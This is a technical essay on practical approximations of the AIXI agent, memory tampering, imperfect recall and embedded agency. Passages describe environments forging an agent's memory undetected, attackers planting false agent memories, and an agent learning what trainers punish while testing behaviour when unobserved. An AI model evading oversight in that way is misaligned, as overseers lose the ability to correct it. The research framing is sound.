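A new leaf's estimate of the probability of a 1 starts at one half, rises to three quarters after a single 1, and never reaches certainty. AIXI's deterministic programs are more brittle, since a single wrong prediction eliminates them.

The first bit only provides context, so the trees have four bits to predict. The unbranched tree gives them a probability of 3/128. The branching tree gives them $\frac38\times\frac38$, or 18/128, because both bits that followed a 0 were 1s and both that followed a 1 were 0s. The two trees began with equal weight, so the branching tree now has six times the weight of the other. The branching tree puts the chance of a 1 next at 5/6 and the unbranched tree puts it at 1/2, so the mixture gives a 79% chance that the left door will be locked on the sixth morning.

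The difficulty is the number of trees. There are 2 with a depth of at most one, 26 with a depth of at most three and 458,330 with a depth of at most five. Context tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, averages over all of them exactly without listing them. It stores one full tree with counts at every node, and computes for each node $n$ above the bottom level

$$P_n=\tfrac12 P_{\text{counts}}(n)+\tfrac12 P_{n0}\,P_{n1}.$$

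The first term treats the node as a leaf and uses its own counts. The second covers the case where one more bit of the past matters, and multiplies the values from the two nodes below. When the values are calculated from the bottom up, the value at the root equals the weighted sum over every possible tree. A new bit changes only the nodes along one path, which is six nodes for a depth of five. The weights also keep AIXI's preference for simplicity. Each node above the maximum depth adds one bit to a tree's description, so smaller trees start with more weight.

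The agent keeps a separate full tree for each bit of the percept, because one tree for all the data would mix up bits with different meanings, such as the first bit of an observation and the last bit of a reward.

For planning, the agent simulates possible futures, usually a few hundred or a few thousand before each action. A simulation starts from the real history and moves down a tree of futures that earlier simulations have explored. At each step it picks the action with the highest value of

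$$\hat V(ha)+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, of earlier simulations that took action $a$ after history $h$. $T$ counts visits, so the square root favours actions that the agent has rarely tried, and the constant $C$ controls how strongly. When a simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the search tree, it adds a node, finishes with random actions, and averages the total reward into every node on its path. With enough simulations, the estimates converge to those of a full search.

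The mixture also supplies the imagined percepts. During a simulation, the agent updates its counts as if those percepts had happened, and afterwards it reverses those updates. The simulation therefore affects the agent's next action but not what it has learned.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems. They first let it explore, then measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles without exploration.

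| Problem | What makes it hard | Cycles of experience | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | Every observation is the same | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | Different places look alike | 2,500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | Listening at two doors gives the right answer 85% of the time | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | The agent can hear the tiger only while seated but has to stand to open a door | 50,000 | 3.97 |
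| 4 × 4 grid | Every observation is the same | 25,000 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | There are 19,683 possible observations | 500,000 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | The opponent repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | The opponent's card is hidden | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |

They describe these results as optimal or nearly optimal. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent matched or beat two earlier learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem. Planning several steps ahead made little difference except in Extended Tiger, where a simpler planner that simulated random play after the first action scored −0.97. The agent took 0.1 to 12.6 seconds to choose each action.

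A larger test was a version of the arcade game Pacman with about $10^{60}$ underlying states, in which the agent could sense only nearby walls, food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It also behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view.

### What a window of recent bits leaves out

A suffix tree of depth $D$ makes the same prediction for any two histories that end in the same $D$ bits. In Pacman, $D$ was 96 and each cycle took 26 bits, so the agent's predictions used fewer than four cycles of the past. Veness and colleagues don't explain the erratic behaviour in corridors, but an agent with such a short window may well have lost information about where it came from. The agent keeps a full history, as AIXI does, but its predictions can use the older parts only through the counts.

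A longer window helps less than one might expect. Suppose the robot needs to know whether the left door was locked on at least 16 of the last 30 mornings. The answer is a single bit, but a suffix tree that reads the mornings one by one needs about 300 million leaves to compute it, and each leaf has to learn its prediction from its own experience. Counting also requires a long window. If the caretaker moves the lock on every hundredth morning, the window has to reach back a hundred mornings to include the last move.

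The theory gives a more exact account of the loss. If $\mu$ is the true environment and the mixture contains the hypotheses $\rho$ with starting weights $w_\rho$, the total expected squared error of the mixture's predictions over $n$ cycles is at most

$$\min_{\rho}\left\{\ln\frac{1}{w_\rho}+D_n(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\right\},$$

where $D_n$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true environment and the hypothesis over those cycles. AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, so one hypothesis equals $\mu$, its divergence is zero, and the bound stays constant forever. A mixture of suffix trees may have no hypothesis close to $\mu$. The divergence can then keep growing, and more experience won't remove the error. Veness and colleagues proved that the error per cycle does vanish if the rules never change and the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles, provided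 the trees are deep enough.

That is a small fraction of what AIXI covers. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound. To extend it, they proposed letting each level of the tree branch on a predicate, a yes-or-no function of the whole history, instead of on a recent bit. Context tree weighting would work as before. The question "Was the left door locked on at least 16 of the last 30 mornings?" would then need one branching and two leaves.

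### Scoring a state by code length

An agent with predicates available needs a way to tell good ones from bad. Hutter had proposed one in 2009, in a framework called feature reinforcement learning. The agent looks for a state abstraction $\phi$ under which the states and rewards form a Markov decision process, where the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

The framework ranks abstractions by how briefly they let the agent encode its experience. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, give Hutter's cost after $n$ cycles as

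$$\text{Cost}(n,\phi)=CL(s_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})+CL(r_{1:n}\mid s_{1:n},a_{1:n})+CL(\phi).$$

$CL$ is a code length in bits. The three terms are the code lengths of the states given the actions, the rewards given the states and actions, and $\phi$ itself.

The nightly lock shows how the terms balance. Suppose the robot pushes one door at random on each of 100 mornings, gets a reward of 1 if it opens, and encodes everything with the counting rule from the suffix trees. If $\phi$ puts every history into one state, the states take no bits, but the rewards look like coin tosses and take about 106 bits. If $\phi$ preserves the whole history, no state recurs, so the counts never build up and the rewards alone take 100 bits. If the state is which door was locked yesterday, the states take about 13 bits in total and so do the rewards. Together they need about a quarter as many bits as either alternative,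 not counting the description of $\phi$.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues found that the first term, the code length of the states, can mislead. For example, a caretaker might toss a coin each night to decide which door to lock, and set a lamp to show the result. A state that includes the lamp predicts every reward, but the lamp is random, so encoding it takes about 110 bits. Under Hutter's formula, a single state that ignores the lamp therefore scores better, even though the lamp would show the robot which door to push. The researchers dropped the first term and kept only the code lengths of the rewards and of $\phi$. The lamp state then takes 13 bits and the single state 106.

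### Φ-AIXI-CTW: predicates from higher-order logic

Their agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, starts with a large pool of predicates written in higher-order logic, in which functions can take other functions as inputs, so it is easy to build complicated predicates from simple parts. One part might compute the percentage of the last $N$ cycles in which the agent took a certain action, a second might convert that percentage to binary, and a third might check whether a particular bit is 1. The language also allows background knowledge in the form of equations and rules, which a theorem prover can use to evaluate predicates.

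In Jackpot, one of the smaller tests, every observation is the same, and a bet is likely to pay only on cycles whose number is a multiple of certain values. An agent with predicates such as "the number of cycles so far is a multiple of 7" can represent this game directly.

An agent with $D$ predicates evaluates each one on a given history, and the resulting string of $D$ bits is the state. A context tree that branches on predicates then mixes over roughly $2^{2^D}$ abstractions in time proportional to $D$. With more than a thousand predicates, even this is too slow and needs too much data, so the agent first discards most of them.

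The selection procedure handles each reward value separately so that it doesn't discard predicates that predict a rare but important reward. It marks each combination of state and action as 1 if that combination makes the reward likely enough compared with all other rewards, and 0 otherwise. It then writes the marks as a binary decision diagram, a compact flowchart of yes-or-no tests, and removes every test that makes no difference to the result. For example, if the mark is 1 exactly when the first and third predicates are both true, it removes the second. The order of the tests affects which ones remain, so the procedure repeats this on many small random subsets of the pool and keeps the predicates that remain most often.

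Φ-AIXI-CTW plans much as MC-AIXI-CTW does, but improves on it by being able to keep the results of earlier simulations for as long as it runs. This is possible because the agent returns to the same states, whereas AIXI's history never repeats.

### Controlling an epidemic

The main experiment was a simulated epidemic on a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 links between them, which Yang-Zhao and colleagues took from a record of emails. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and has one of three levels of immunity, so the network has more than $10^{1,222}$ possible states. A susceptible person with $k$ infectious neighbours becomes exposed with probability

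$$\frac{1-(1-\beta)^k}{\omega},$$

where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $\omega$ is the person's immunity level. The agent sees only a test result for each person, which is positive, negative or unknown.

In each cycle, the agent can do nothing, quarantine some share of the best-connected people, or vaccinate a fifth of the population chosen by their centrality in the network. Its reward falls by 1 for each person quarantined, by 0.5 for each person vaccinated, and by 1 or 10, depending on the experiment, for each positive test. Ending the epidemic adds 2 per person. The researchers also compared a weak vaccine, which divides the risk of infection by 2 after one dose and by 4 after two, with a strong one, which divides it by 10 and 20.

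Of the 1,489 predicates generated, between 23 and 34 were kept in each experiment. With the weak vaccine and costly infections, the agent learned to quarantine almost all the time and ended the epidemic quickly. With the strong vaccine, it mostly vaccinated and quarantined only at certain moments. U-Tree and PARSS, another method that builds states with decision trees, had the same pool of predicates but did not improve at all.

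In the most informative comparison, Yang-Zhao and colleagues gave Φ-AIXI-CTW 30 predicates chosen from the same pool by a random forest, a standard statistical method for selecting features, instead of by the agent's own procedure. The agent's reward fell during training and its actions showed no clear pattern. The random forest had picked predicates about recent trends in reward but none about how fast the infection rate was changing, while the agent's own procedure had picked between seven and nine predicates about that rate of change. The researchers thought this probably explained the difference. The mixture, the planner and the epidemic were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the choice of representation alone can decide whether such an agent learns anything.

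The pool also contained 20 predicates based on an approximate belief state. A program estimated the hidden state of the network from 100 simulated epidemics, and the predicates tested the infection rate in that estimate. The agent's procedure kept none of these predicates. One hundred simulations are far too few for a network of this size, and the estimate tends to end up depending on only a handful of them. The belief state works well in the problem with two doors, but here a poor approximation of it was less useful than simple statistics such as the share of positive tests.

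Even the successful agent kept vaccinating people who had already had two doses, although further doses cost money and did nothing. No combination of its predicates could show that a group had already had two doses. The agent saw the same state whether it had vaccinated the group twice or ten times, so more training would not have corrected the mistake.

The experiment's baselines included U-Tree, which dates from 1996, but not MC-AIXI-CTW, so the results don't show how much the logic added to that agent. The researchers acknowledge that their own agent's behaviour was not optimal, except possibly with the weak vaccine.

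### Knowledge that arrives during the agent's life

Φ-AIXI-CTW selects its predicates once, at the start, so a poor selection limits it permanently. In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023), a person can supply new predicates while the agent is running. Each batch becomes a new model, itself a mixture of predicate trees, which is added to the existing models.

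The problem is how much weight to give a newcomer. Models that have been there for a while have a record of predictions, and the newcomer has none. DynamicHedgeAIXI, the agent in the paper, solves this by treating a new model as though all its past predictions had been the same as the agent's own. It weights each model by the probability the model gave to the rewards that actually occurred, so the newcomer's starting weight is

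$$w_{\text{new}}=e^{-L_t},\qquad L_t=-\sum_{s\le t}\log x_s(r_s),$$

where $x_s(r_s)$ is the probability that the agent's whole mixture gave to the reward in cycle $s$. As long as models only join and none leave, this works out as the average weight of the models already present.

If three models hold 90%, 8% and 2% of the weight, a fourth therefore enters with 25%, and the others shrink to 67.5%, 6% and 1.5%. If the new model then gives each actual reward twice the probability that the leading model does, it has about twelve times the leading model's weight after five cycles, while a new model that predicts badly loses its share just as quickly.

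Memory is limited, so the agent also has to drop old models. Yang-Zhao and colleagues proved a bound that allows for this. It compares the value the agent expects from its mixture with the value expected under the best sequence of available models, where the sequence can switch only to a model that has just arrived. Over $T$ cycles, the total squared difference is at most

$$4kH^3r_{\max}^2\log N.$$

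Here $k$ is the number of switches, $H$ is how many cycles ahead the agent plans, $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $N$ is the number of models the agent has ever received. Because of the logarithm, increasing $N$ from 10 to 1,000 only triples the bound. But the bound is relative to the best model supplied, so an agent given only poor models can meet it and still perform badly.

In the experiments, a program stood in for the human. The researchers sorted the predicates for each task into informative and uninformative ones. Every 4,000 cycles, the agent dropped its lowest-weighted model and received a new one. Five per cent of the first model's predicates were informative, and the share rose by five percentage points with each new model.

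On the epidemic task and a task in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, DynamicHedgeAIXI learned nothing until useful models began to arrive, then improved rapidly. U-Tree and PARSS did far worse. A version of DynamicHedgeAIXI that gave each new model the weight of the one it replaced improved more slowly, because that weight was always the lowest in the mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, where two predicates describe the opponent completely, U-Tree found them quickly and was more stable, although DynamicHedgeAIXI eventually played optimally too. These results support the rule for weighting new models. They do not show whether real experts could supply such predicates, and Yang-Zhao and colleagues name the "huge burden of learning" on the expert as a key limitation.

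### Who supplies the predicates

MC-AIXI-CTW doesn't need people to supply predicates, although Veness and colleagues chose the bit encoding, tree depth and planning horizon separately for each problem. For the epidemic problem, researchers gave Φ-AIXI-CTW much more, including a map of the contact network, the general form of the disease model and handwritten templates for all 1,489 predicates. In the injection experiments, they also decided which predicates were informative. Among these three agents, those that can handle more kinds of environment also rely more on people's existing knowledge of the particular environment.

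In principle, predicates restore all the generality that suffix trees lose. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which adapts DynamicHedgeAIXI to settings with several agents, cites proofs that trees with higher-order predicates can represent every computable environment, including those that depend on the entire history. This result is modest because a predicate can be any computable yes-or-no function, including one that runs the correct program for the environment and reports the next bit it prints. Anyone who could write that predicate would already have solved the agent's problem. An agent with a finite set of predicates covers only the environments that those predicates can describe, and the proofs don't provide a way to choose which predicate to add next.

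*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) replaces AIXI's mixture of environments with a broad mixture of return-predictors, which forecast the total reward over the coming cycles. A robot using these predictors could learn that pushing the left door is worth 2.5 without any hypothesis about what it will see afterwards. The agent doesn't need to model every percept, but the designer still has to choose a class of predictors and their starting weights.

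Part of the expert's work could be automated. Yang-Zhao and colleagues suggest running the selection procedure from Φ-AIXI-CTW repeatedly on small batches of new predicates. However, that procedure only chooses from a given pool, and in the epidemic no selection from it would have indicated that a group had already had two doses. Yang-Zhao and colleagues consider methods that invent new predicates from data an important direction for future work.

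## When the world can alter an agent's memory

Every agent described so far plans from a record of the past that only the agent can write. A real robot keeps that record on a memory card, which is part of its environment. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) examined what happens to a universal agent when its environment can rewrite the record. They assumed that the agent's code cannot change, and left changes to the code for a companion paper. They proved some results as theorems and labelled others "statements" because they had only informal arguments for them.

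### False histories

AIXI normally receives a percept in each cycle and adds it to its history. In one model, the environment instead outputs the agent's whole memory in every cycle, so the agent's history may differ from what happened. The agent assumes the history is true and takes the action that would be best if it were. A history is true if it has one entry for every past cycle and each version extends the previous one without changing it, and counterfeit otherwise.

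Suppose a caretaker can edit the delivery robot's memory card between pushes. The robot follows a fixed rule of staying with a door that opened and switching after a failure. If it finds the entries "left, failed; left, opened", it can conclude that someone has changed the card, because it would have pushed the right door after the failure. Orseau and Ring proved more generally that an agent with a deterministic policy can work out what it would have done at each point in the recorded history, and that if any recorded action differs, the history is counterfeit.

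They also proved that an environment can make changes at a steady rate and never fail this test. For example, after every ten pushes, the caretaker could delete the last five from the card and change the result of the last one left. The card then shows no later action that could conflict with the false result, and the robot bases its next push on that result, as its rule requires. After 1,000 pushes, the card has about 500 entries and the caretaker has altered it about 100 times, yet every entry agrees with the rule. The caretaker can also learn how the robot responds to different results from the same position, much as a player reloads a saved game to try another move.

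A robot with a trustworthy clock would notice the 500 missing entries. To hide the gap, the caretaker would have to invent entries, which requires knowing what the robot would have done. Universal agents seem to have an advantage, because their policies are in general incomputable, while environments in the theory are computable programs. Orseau and Ring asked how far this protects three kinds of agent that have a clock, but gave only informal arguments.

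A prediction-seeking agent gets a reward of 1 for each percept it predicts correctly. In an environment that always outputs 0, or one that always outputs 1, the agent makes finitely many mistakes, and after that a program can compute its behaviour. A third environment can therefore store the agent's early actions from both cases and compute the later ones. It then switches the agent's memory between the two histories, so that the agent remembers only zeros in one cycle and only ones in the next. Both histories have the right length and contain only actions the agent would have taken, so it never detects any of the changes.

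The same attack works on reward-seeking agents such as AIXI, because in some environments they stop exploring and settle into computable behaviour. Extra exploration may not protect them. To do well in the long run, an agent has to spend a growing share of its cycles on the actions it already thinks best, and an environment that can predict those cycles can alter the agent's memory only during them. Encrypting the history would, at best, help only in environments that let the agent write to its own memory.

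Orseau and Ring argued that a knowledge-seeking agent, which prefers the actions most likely to rule out hypotheses, is much harder to deceive. If a program could predict the agent's actions, there would be a second computable environment that matched the true one whenever the agent acted as predicted and differed whenever it didn't. The agent, always acting as predicted, would never find out which of the two it was in. (Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior relies on a similar environment.) But Orseau had already proved that this agent eventually learns its environment, so its actions must be unpredictable. An environment that can't predict them can make only finitely many changes before the agent can detect one.

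They cautioned that nobody had ruled out an environment that could turn a real history into a false but consistent one by a mechanical transformation, without predicting anything. The argument also covers only deterministic environments. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that one type of knowledge-seeking agent, which maximises the entropy of its percepts, gets distracted by noise in random environments.

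### When a random choice beats every fixed rule

Orseau and Ring's theorem about deterministic agents holds for any form of memory. In the environment they constructed, the agent's memory after the first cycle is a note that reads "no reward". In the second cycle, the environment records the agent's action and leaves the same note. From the third cycle on, it gives a reward of 1 for any other action and leaves a note that reads "reward". If the agent repeats its action from the second cycle, it gets a reward of 0 and the "no reward" note again.

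A deterministic agent finds the same note in the third cycle as in the second, so it takes the same action and earns nothing, and this repeats in every later cycle. An agent that chooses between two doors by tossing a coin picks a different door from the one it chose in the second cycle half the time, so its average reward approaches 1/2.

For a larger set of actions $A$, the paper gives the random agent's average as $1/|A|$, and Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, repeats this figure. It doesn't fit the construction, which pays for every action except one. A uniformly random agent picks a paying action with probability

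$$1-\frac{1}{|A|},$$

which is 3/4 for four actions, where the printed formula gives 1/4. The two agree only when there are two actions. The theorem holds either way, but with the corrected figure the random agent's advantage grows with the number of actions instead of shrinking.

The agent can do better than a uniform choice because it can read its note. Suppose it pushes the right door 99% of the time after "no reward" and always pushes the left door after "reward". Its second action has a 99% chance of being a push on the right door. If it is, the agent will eventually push the left door by chance, get a reward, and keep pushing left for a reward in every later cycle. Including the other 1% of cases, its expected long-run average reward is about 0.995. An agent needs very little randomness to do well in this environment, but without any it never gets its first reward.

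### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can make randomness useful even when nobody tampers with anything. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who plans his trip home while sitting in a bar. The second exit on the highway leads home, which is worth 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. A plan to exit always gets 0 and a plan to continue always gets 1. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, he can expect

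$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p=2/3$, where it equals 4/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein, following earlier work by Isbell, prove that randomising can beat the best fixed plan only if the decision maker is absent-minded, meaning he may face the same situation twice in one course of events without being able to tell the two occasions apart. Forgetting a fact isn't enough. Orseau and Ring's environment meets the condition, since the agent finds the same note in the second and third cycles. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that a single agent with perfect recall can never do better by randomising than by following the best fixed plan, even if it can't see the full state of the world. A robot with a reliable log could therefore deal with the two doors just as well without a coin.

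The driver's plan no longer looks best to him once he is on the road. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so at any exit he should believe with probability 3/5 that it is the first. If he now recalculates the best $p$ for this exit and any later one, he gets 1/3 instead of 2/3, although he has learned nothing that he didn't expect. Recalculating leaves $p$ unchanged only if it is 4/9, which has an expected value of only 1.19 when judged from the bar.

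In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is a paradox. They argue that the driver at an exit controls only what he does there and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, then leaving and continuing at this one are both worth 8/5, so he has no reason to change the plan. In a reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein saw no compelling reason to treat this as the only correct reading and remained undecided. They had agreed from the start that committing to the plan made at the bar is the right rule. An agent that can commit to a policy in advance therefore avoids the dispute, though it still has to find the policy.

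Finding the best plan can be very hard for an agent without perfect recall. With perfect recall, an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. Without it, Tewolde and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard, even for trees of depth three in which every decision looks the same to the agent. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested algorithms on 61 such problems, and a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer failed on all but tiny ones. Faster methods look for a plan that no one-time deviation improves, which is Aumann, Hart and Perry's condition. Such a plan may still be poor. For instance, an agent that forgets its first move can be stuck with a bad pair of moves because changing either one alone makes things worse.

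### How probable is this memory?

An agent that can't trust its memory may not know what environment it is in, what it has done or how many cycles have passed. Orseau and Ring wanted such an agent to be able to judge which environments were likely to have produced its present memory. AIXI can do this because its past is fixed and only its future can branch. An agent without a known past has to simulate its earlier selves to learn how it got here, but those selves were simulating later ones, including the present one, so the calculation never ends.

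They stopped the regress by treating every past sequence of actions as equally likely. If $N_q(m,t)$ is the number of action sequences of length $t$ after which program $q$ outputs the memory $m$, their definition amounts to

$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_q w_q\sum_t\frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma}\cdot\frac{N_q(m,t)}{|A|^t}.$$

Here $w_q$ is the program's weight under the universal prior, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of the discounts $\gamma_t$. The discounts give earlier cycles more weight, because equal weights on infinitely many cycles can't add up to one.

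Suppose the robot finds the memory 111, where 1 stands for a push on the left and 0 for a push on the right, and that $\gamma_t/\Gamma$ is 1/2 for the first cycle, 1/4 for the second and so on. The calculation for three invented programs looks like this.

| What the program writes to memory | Length | Weight | Chance of 111 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the robot's actions so far | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/8 × 1/8 | 1/1,024 |
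| One more 1 in every cycle | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/8 | 8/1,024 |
| Always 111 | 7 bits | 1/128 | 1 | 8/1,024 |

The copying program gets 1/17 of the total, so the robot should assign a probability of about 6% to its memory being a record of what it did. It can also estimate the time. The first two programs output 111 only in the third cycle and the last one outputs it in every cycle, so the probability that this is the third cycle is 10/17, or about 59%.

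Orseau and Ring got a similar result for long random memories, where the copying program has little influence compared with a more complex program that always outputs the same string. If the discount halves every cycle, a record of 100 actions is penalised by a factor of $2^{100}$ for its length alone. They also considered $\gamma_t=2^{-K(t)}$, which discounts each cycle by the complexity of its number and so penalises long records much less. The choice of discount can therefore determine whether the agent believes its own memory. They suspected that there may be no canonical way to assign these probabilities.

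The definition also requires an enormous amount of computation. Like AIXI's mixture, it covers all programs and is incomputable. AIXI has a record of its actions, so it needs to run each program over the past only once. This agent saves storage by keeping no log, but it then has to consider every possible past. With four actions, there are about $10^{18}$ sequences of 30 cycles for each program, and the agent has to include all the other lengths as well.

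The proposals most similar to this prior come from theories of observers. *Summary of UDASSA* describes a proposal that gives any pattern of information, including a conscious observer, the probability that a universal machine running a random program will print it. *Law without law* (2017) starts from an observer's present state, including all its memories, and uses a version of algorithmic probability to predict the next state. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) applies the same approach to "self states" in general. Unlike these, Orseau and Ring's version explicitly averages over an agent's possible actions, because they needed the prior to choose the agent's next action.

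### What to store and what to trust

Piccione and Rubinstein set aside the trade-off between having more memory and the resources it requires, and Orseau and Ring let the environment control all of the memory. Their results are still relevant to what a finite agent should store. The test for false histories works because a log is redundant, in that the recorded percepts imply the recorded actions. A belief state has no such redundancy, so the compression that makes an agent efficient also removes the evidence of tampering. If the caretaker changes the robot's $b$ from 5/6 to 1/6, the robot has no other record to check the new number against.

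The test is slow for a real agent, which has to repeat every old decision. If each decision takes a second, as it can for MC-AIXI-CTW, checking 10,000 entries takes almost three hours. The test also conflicts with the case for randomness. If the robot chooses doors by tossing a coin, it could have taken any recorded sequence of actions, so no sequence proves that the record was forged. Orseau and Ring left open how a random agent could check its history.

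A small protected memory would solve much of this. Hibbard proposed that an agent keep secret keys in memory that the environment can neither read nor change, and use them to authenticate a larger, vulnerable store. The agent computes a short code from the key and the stored log, and nobody without the key can produce a valid code for an altered log. The caretaker could still restore last week's card, because last week's code is still valid for it. To prevent this, the protected memory also needs to hold a counter or the latest code. Protected memory can't help with a percept that was false before the agent recorded it. In Orseau and Ring's environment, two protected bits would be enough to replace the coin. They would let the robot count to three, so it could push the left door twice and the right door from then on, and be rewarded every time.

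Sometimes a designer wants the agent to forget. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors. People might trust it with their HIV status only if it deletes the data of everyone it rejects. Who may edit a memory is already a question for current AI agents. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) argues that an agent should not edit its own memories, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes attackers planting false records that persist across sessions.

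To protect an agent's memory, people have to know where it is stored, and good performance doesn't reveal this. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes a test in a T-shaped maze, where an agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor and has to turn the right way at the end. One agent had an internal memory and another did not, but even an agent without one can solve such a task by using its position in the corridor to record the cue. The experimenters therefore moved the agent to a different position partway along the corridor. If the agent returns to its earlier course, it has stored the cue internally. If it continues from the new position, its memory was its position in the corridor, and moving it changed that memory.

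## Agents that are part of the world they model

Anyone who can edit the delivery robot's memory card can probably also reach the computer that reads it. Suppose this computer stands at the end of the corridor and steers the robot by radio. An anvil sits on a shelf above the computer, and the robot can push it off. This would crush the computer, and the robot would never choose another action. If AIXI controlled the robot, none of its hypotheses would describe this event correctly.

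Every program in AIXI's mixture takes actions as input and outputs percepts. A program may simulate the corridor, the shelf and the computer down to the currents in its circuits, but the actions still come from outside the simulation, and AIXI's formula keeps choosing them until the last cycle. The program can predict that the camera image will turn black when the anvil lands, but not that AIXI will stop choosing actions, because no part of the program chooses them. No program in the mixture, however long, can contain AIXI, because AIXI is incomputable and the programs are all computable.

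AIXI would still leave the anvil alone if it expected no reward after the fall. Suppose the robot has been getting a reward of 1 in every cycle, and a 20-bit program predicts that this will continue whatever happens to the anvil. A 32-bit program makes the same predictions until the anvil falls and gives a reward of 0 from then on. Another 32-bit program gives 2 from then on. Each of the longer programs has 1/4,096 of the short one's weight, and no experience before the fall can change these ratios, because all three programs agree up to that point. The expected reward per cycle after the fall is

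$$\frac{4096\times 1+1\times 0+1\times 2}{4098}=1,$$

the same as before it. AIXI is indifferent, and a tiny reward for clearing the shelf would be enough to make it push. Afterwards there would be no agent left to learn from the result.

### Bensinger's criticism and the replies

Critics call this the anvil problem. Rob Bensinger set it out in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between himself and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia first suggests training the agent to fear the anvil by lowering its reward a little whenever it reaches for it. Bensinger replies that the agent would learn what its trainers punish, which may differ from what would destroy it. The agent might also notice that punishment comes only when a trainer's hand is near the button, and test what happens when nobody is there.

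Xia then proposes adding programs that can halt, to give the agent a hypothesis that resembles death. Bensinger answers that such a program is longer than one that carries on as usual, and that nothing in the agent's past favours it, since every run of bad cycles so far has ended. He compares the agent to someone who keeps getting burned and cut while making toast one morning, but who wouldn't conclude that the next attempt will end the universe.

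As Xia points out, people can't predict how an unfamiliar drug will affect their own minds either. But they can watch what it does to others and draw conclusions about themselves. AIXI could see an anvil crush another robot's computer and learn that such robots stop moving, but it can't count itself as one of them, because in its hypotheses a program computes the other robot's choices and no program computes AIXI's.

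AIXI's real defenders have mostly tried to fix its behaviour. Fox, in *Anvil Problem*, mentions an argument that it might be enough in practice to carefully redefine AIXI's off-policy behaviour, which is what the agent does after a history containing actions it would not have chosen. In the dialogue, Xia similarly proposes exposing the agent to minor damage, such as from a magnet that slows one of its arms. After enough of this, a general rule that damage to the computer reduces reward might be shorter than a list of separate exceptions. If the rule meant that the zero-reward program needed only 2 extra bits instead of 12, the expected reward after the fall would drop from 1 to about 0.8, and the robot would leave the anvil alone. It would still expect to go on choosing actions after the fall, so this training can correct the agent's behaviour without correcting its beliefs. The training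 also works only for dangers that have a mild version.

Another defence attributes the failure to the agent's ignorance. The post *failures of an embodied aixi* considers connecting AIXItl's output to its own source code. One commenter expected the agent to replace itself almost immediately with something useless, but thought the same would happen to any agent that started without detailed information about its environment.

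### An agent that the environment computes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the boundary in two steps. In the first, the agent proposes its own next program in each cycle, and the environment returns the program that the agent will actually run, which may be different. A computer of unlimited power outside the environment still runs it. In the second step, the environment runs the program too, so the agent gets only as much computation as its surroundings provide. The value of such an agent is

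$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the whole agent in cycle $t$, both code and memory, written as a string of bits. $\rho$ is the probability that the environment turns the earlier strings into $\pi_t$, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is a discount. The best agent is the initial string $\pi_1$, of at most $l$ bits, with the highest value. This formula has a single max, at the start, whereas AIXI's has one in every cycle. $\rho$ covers everything that happens later, including what an observer would call the agent's decisions.

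In the anvil example, suppose the utility is 1 in each cycle in which the computer still works, over ten equally weighted cycles, and the anvil has a 10% chance of falling by itself in each cycle. A program that ignores the anvil averages 5.9 working cycles. A program that moves it at once, with a 20% risk of dropping it, averages 8, so it is the better agent. Neither program needs a concept of death or a copy of the utility function. Orseau and Ring's own example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern of cells, the agent's "heart", survives the moving patterns that could destroy it.

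Familiar ideas lose their meaning in this framework. The formula has no actions or observations. After the first cycle, $\pi_t$ is only a window onto the part of the environment that the utility depends on, and the heart may drift away from the cells where it started. Orseau and Ring attribute genuine choice to the programmers who pick $\pi_1$, but add that the programmers are also part of the environment. No agent can be universally optimal either, because once the environment contains the agent's code, for every agent there is an environment that always gives it 0 and gives every other agent 1.

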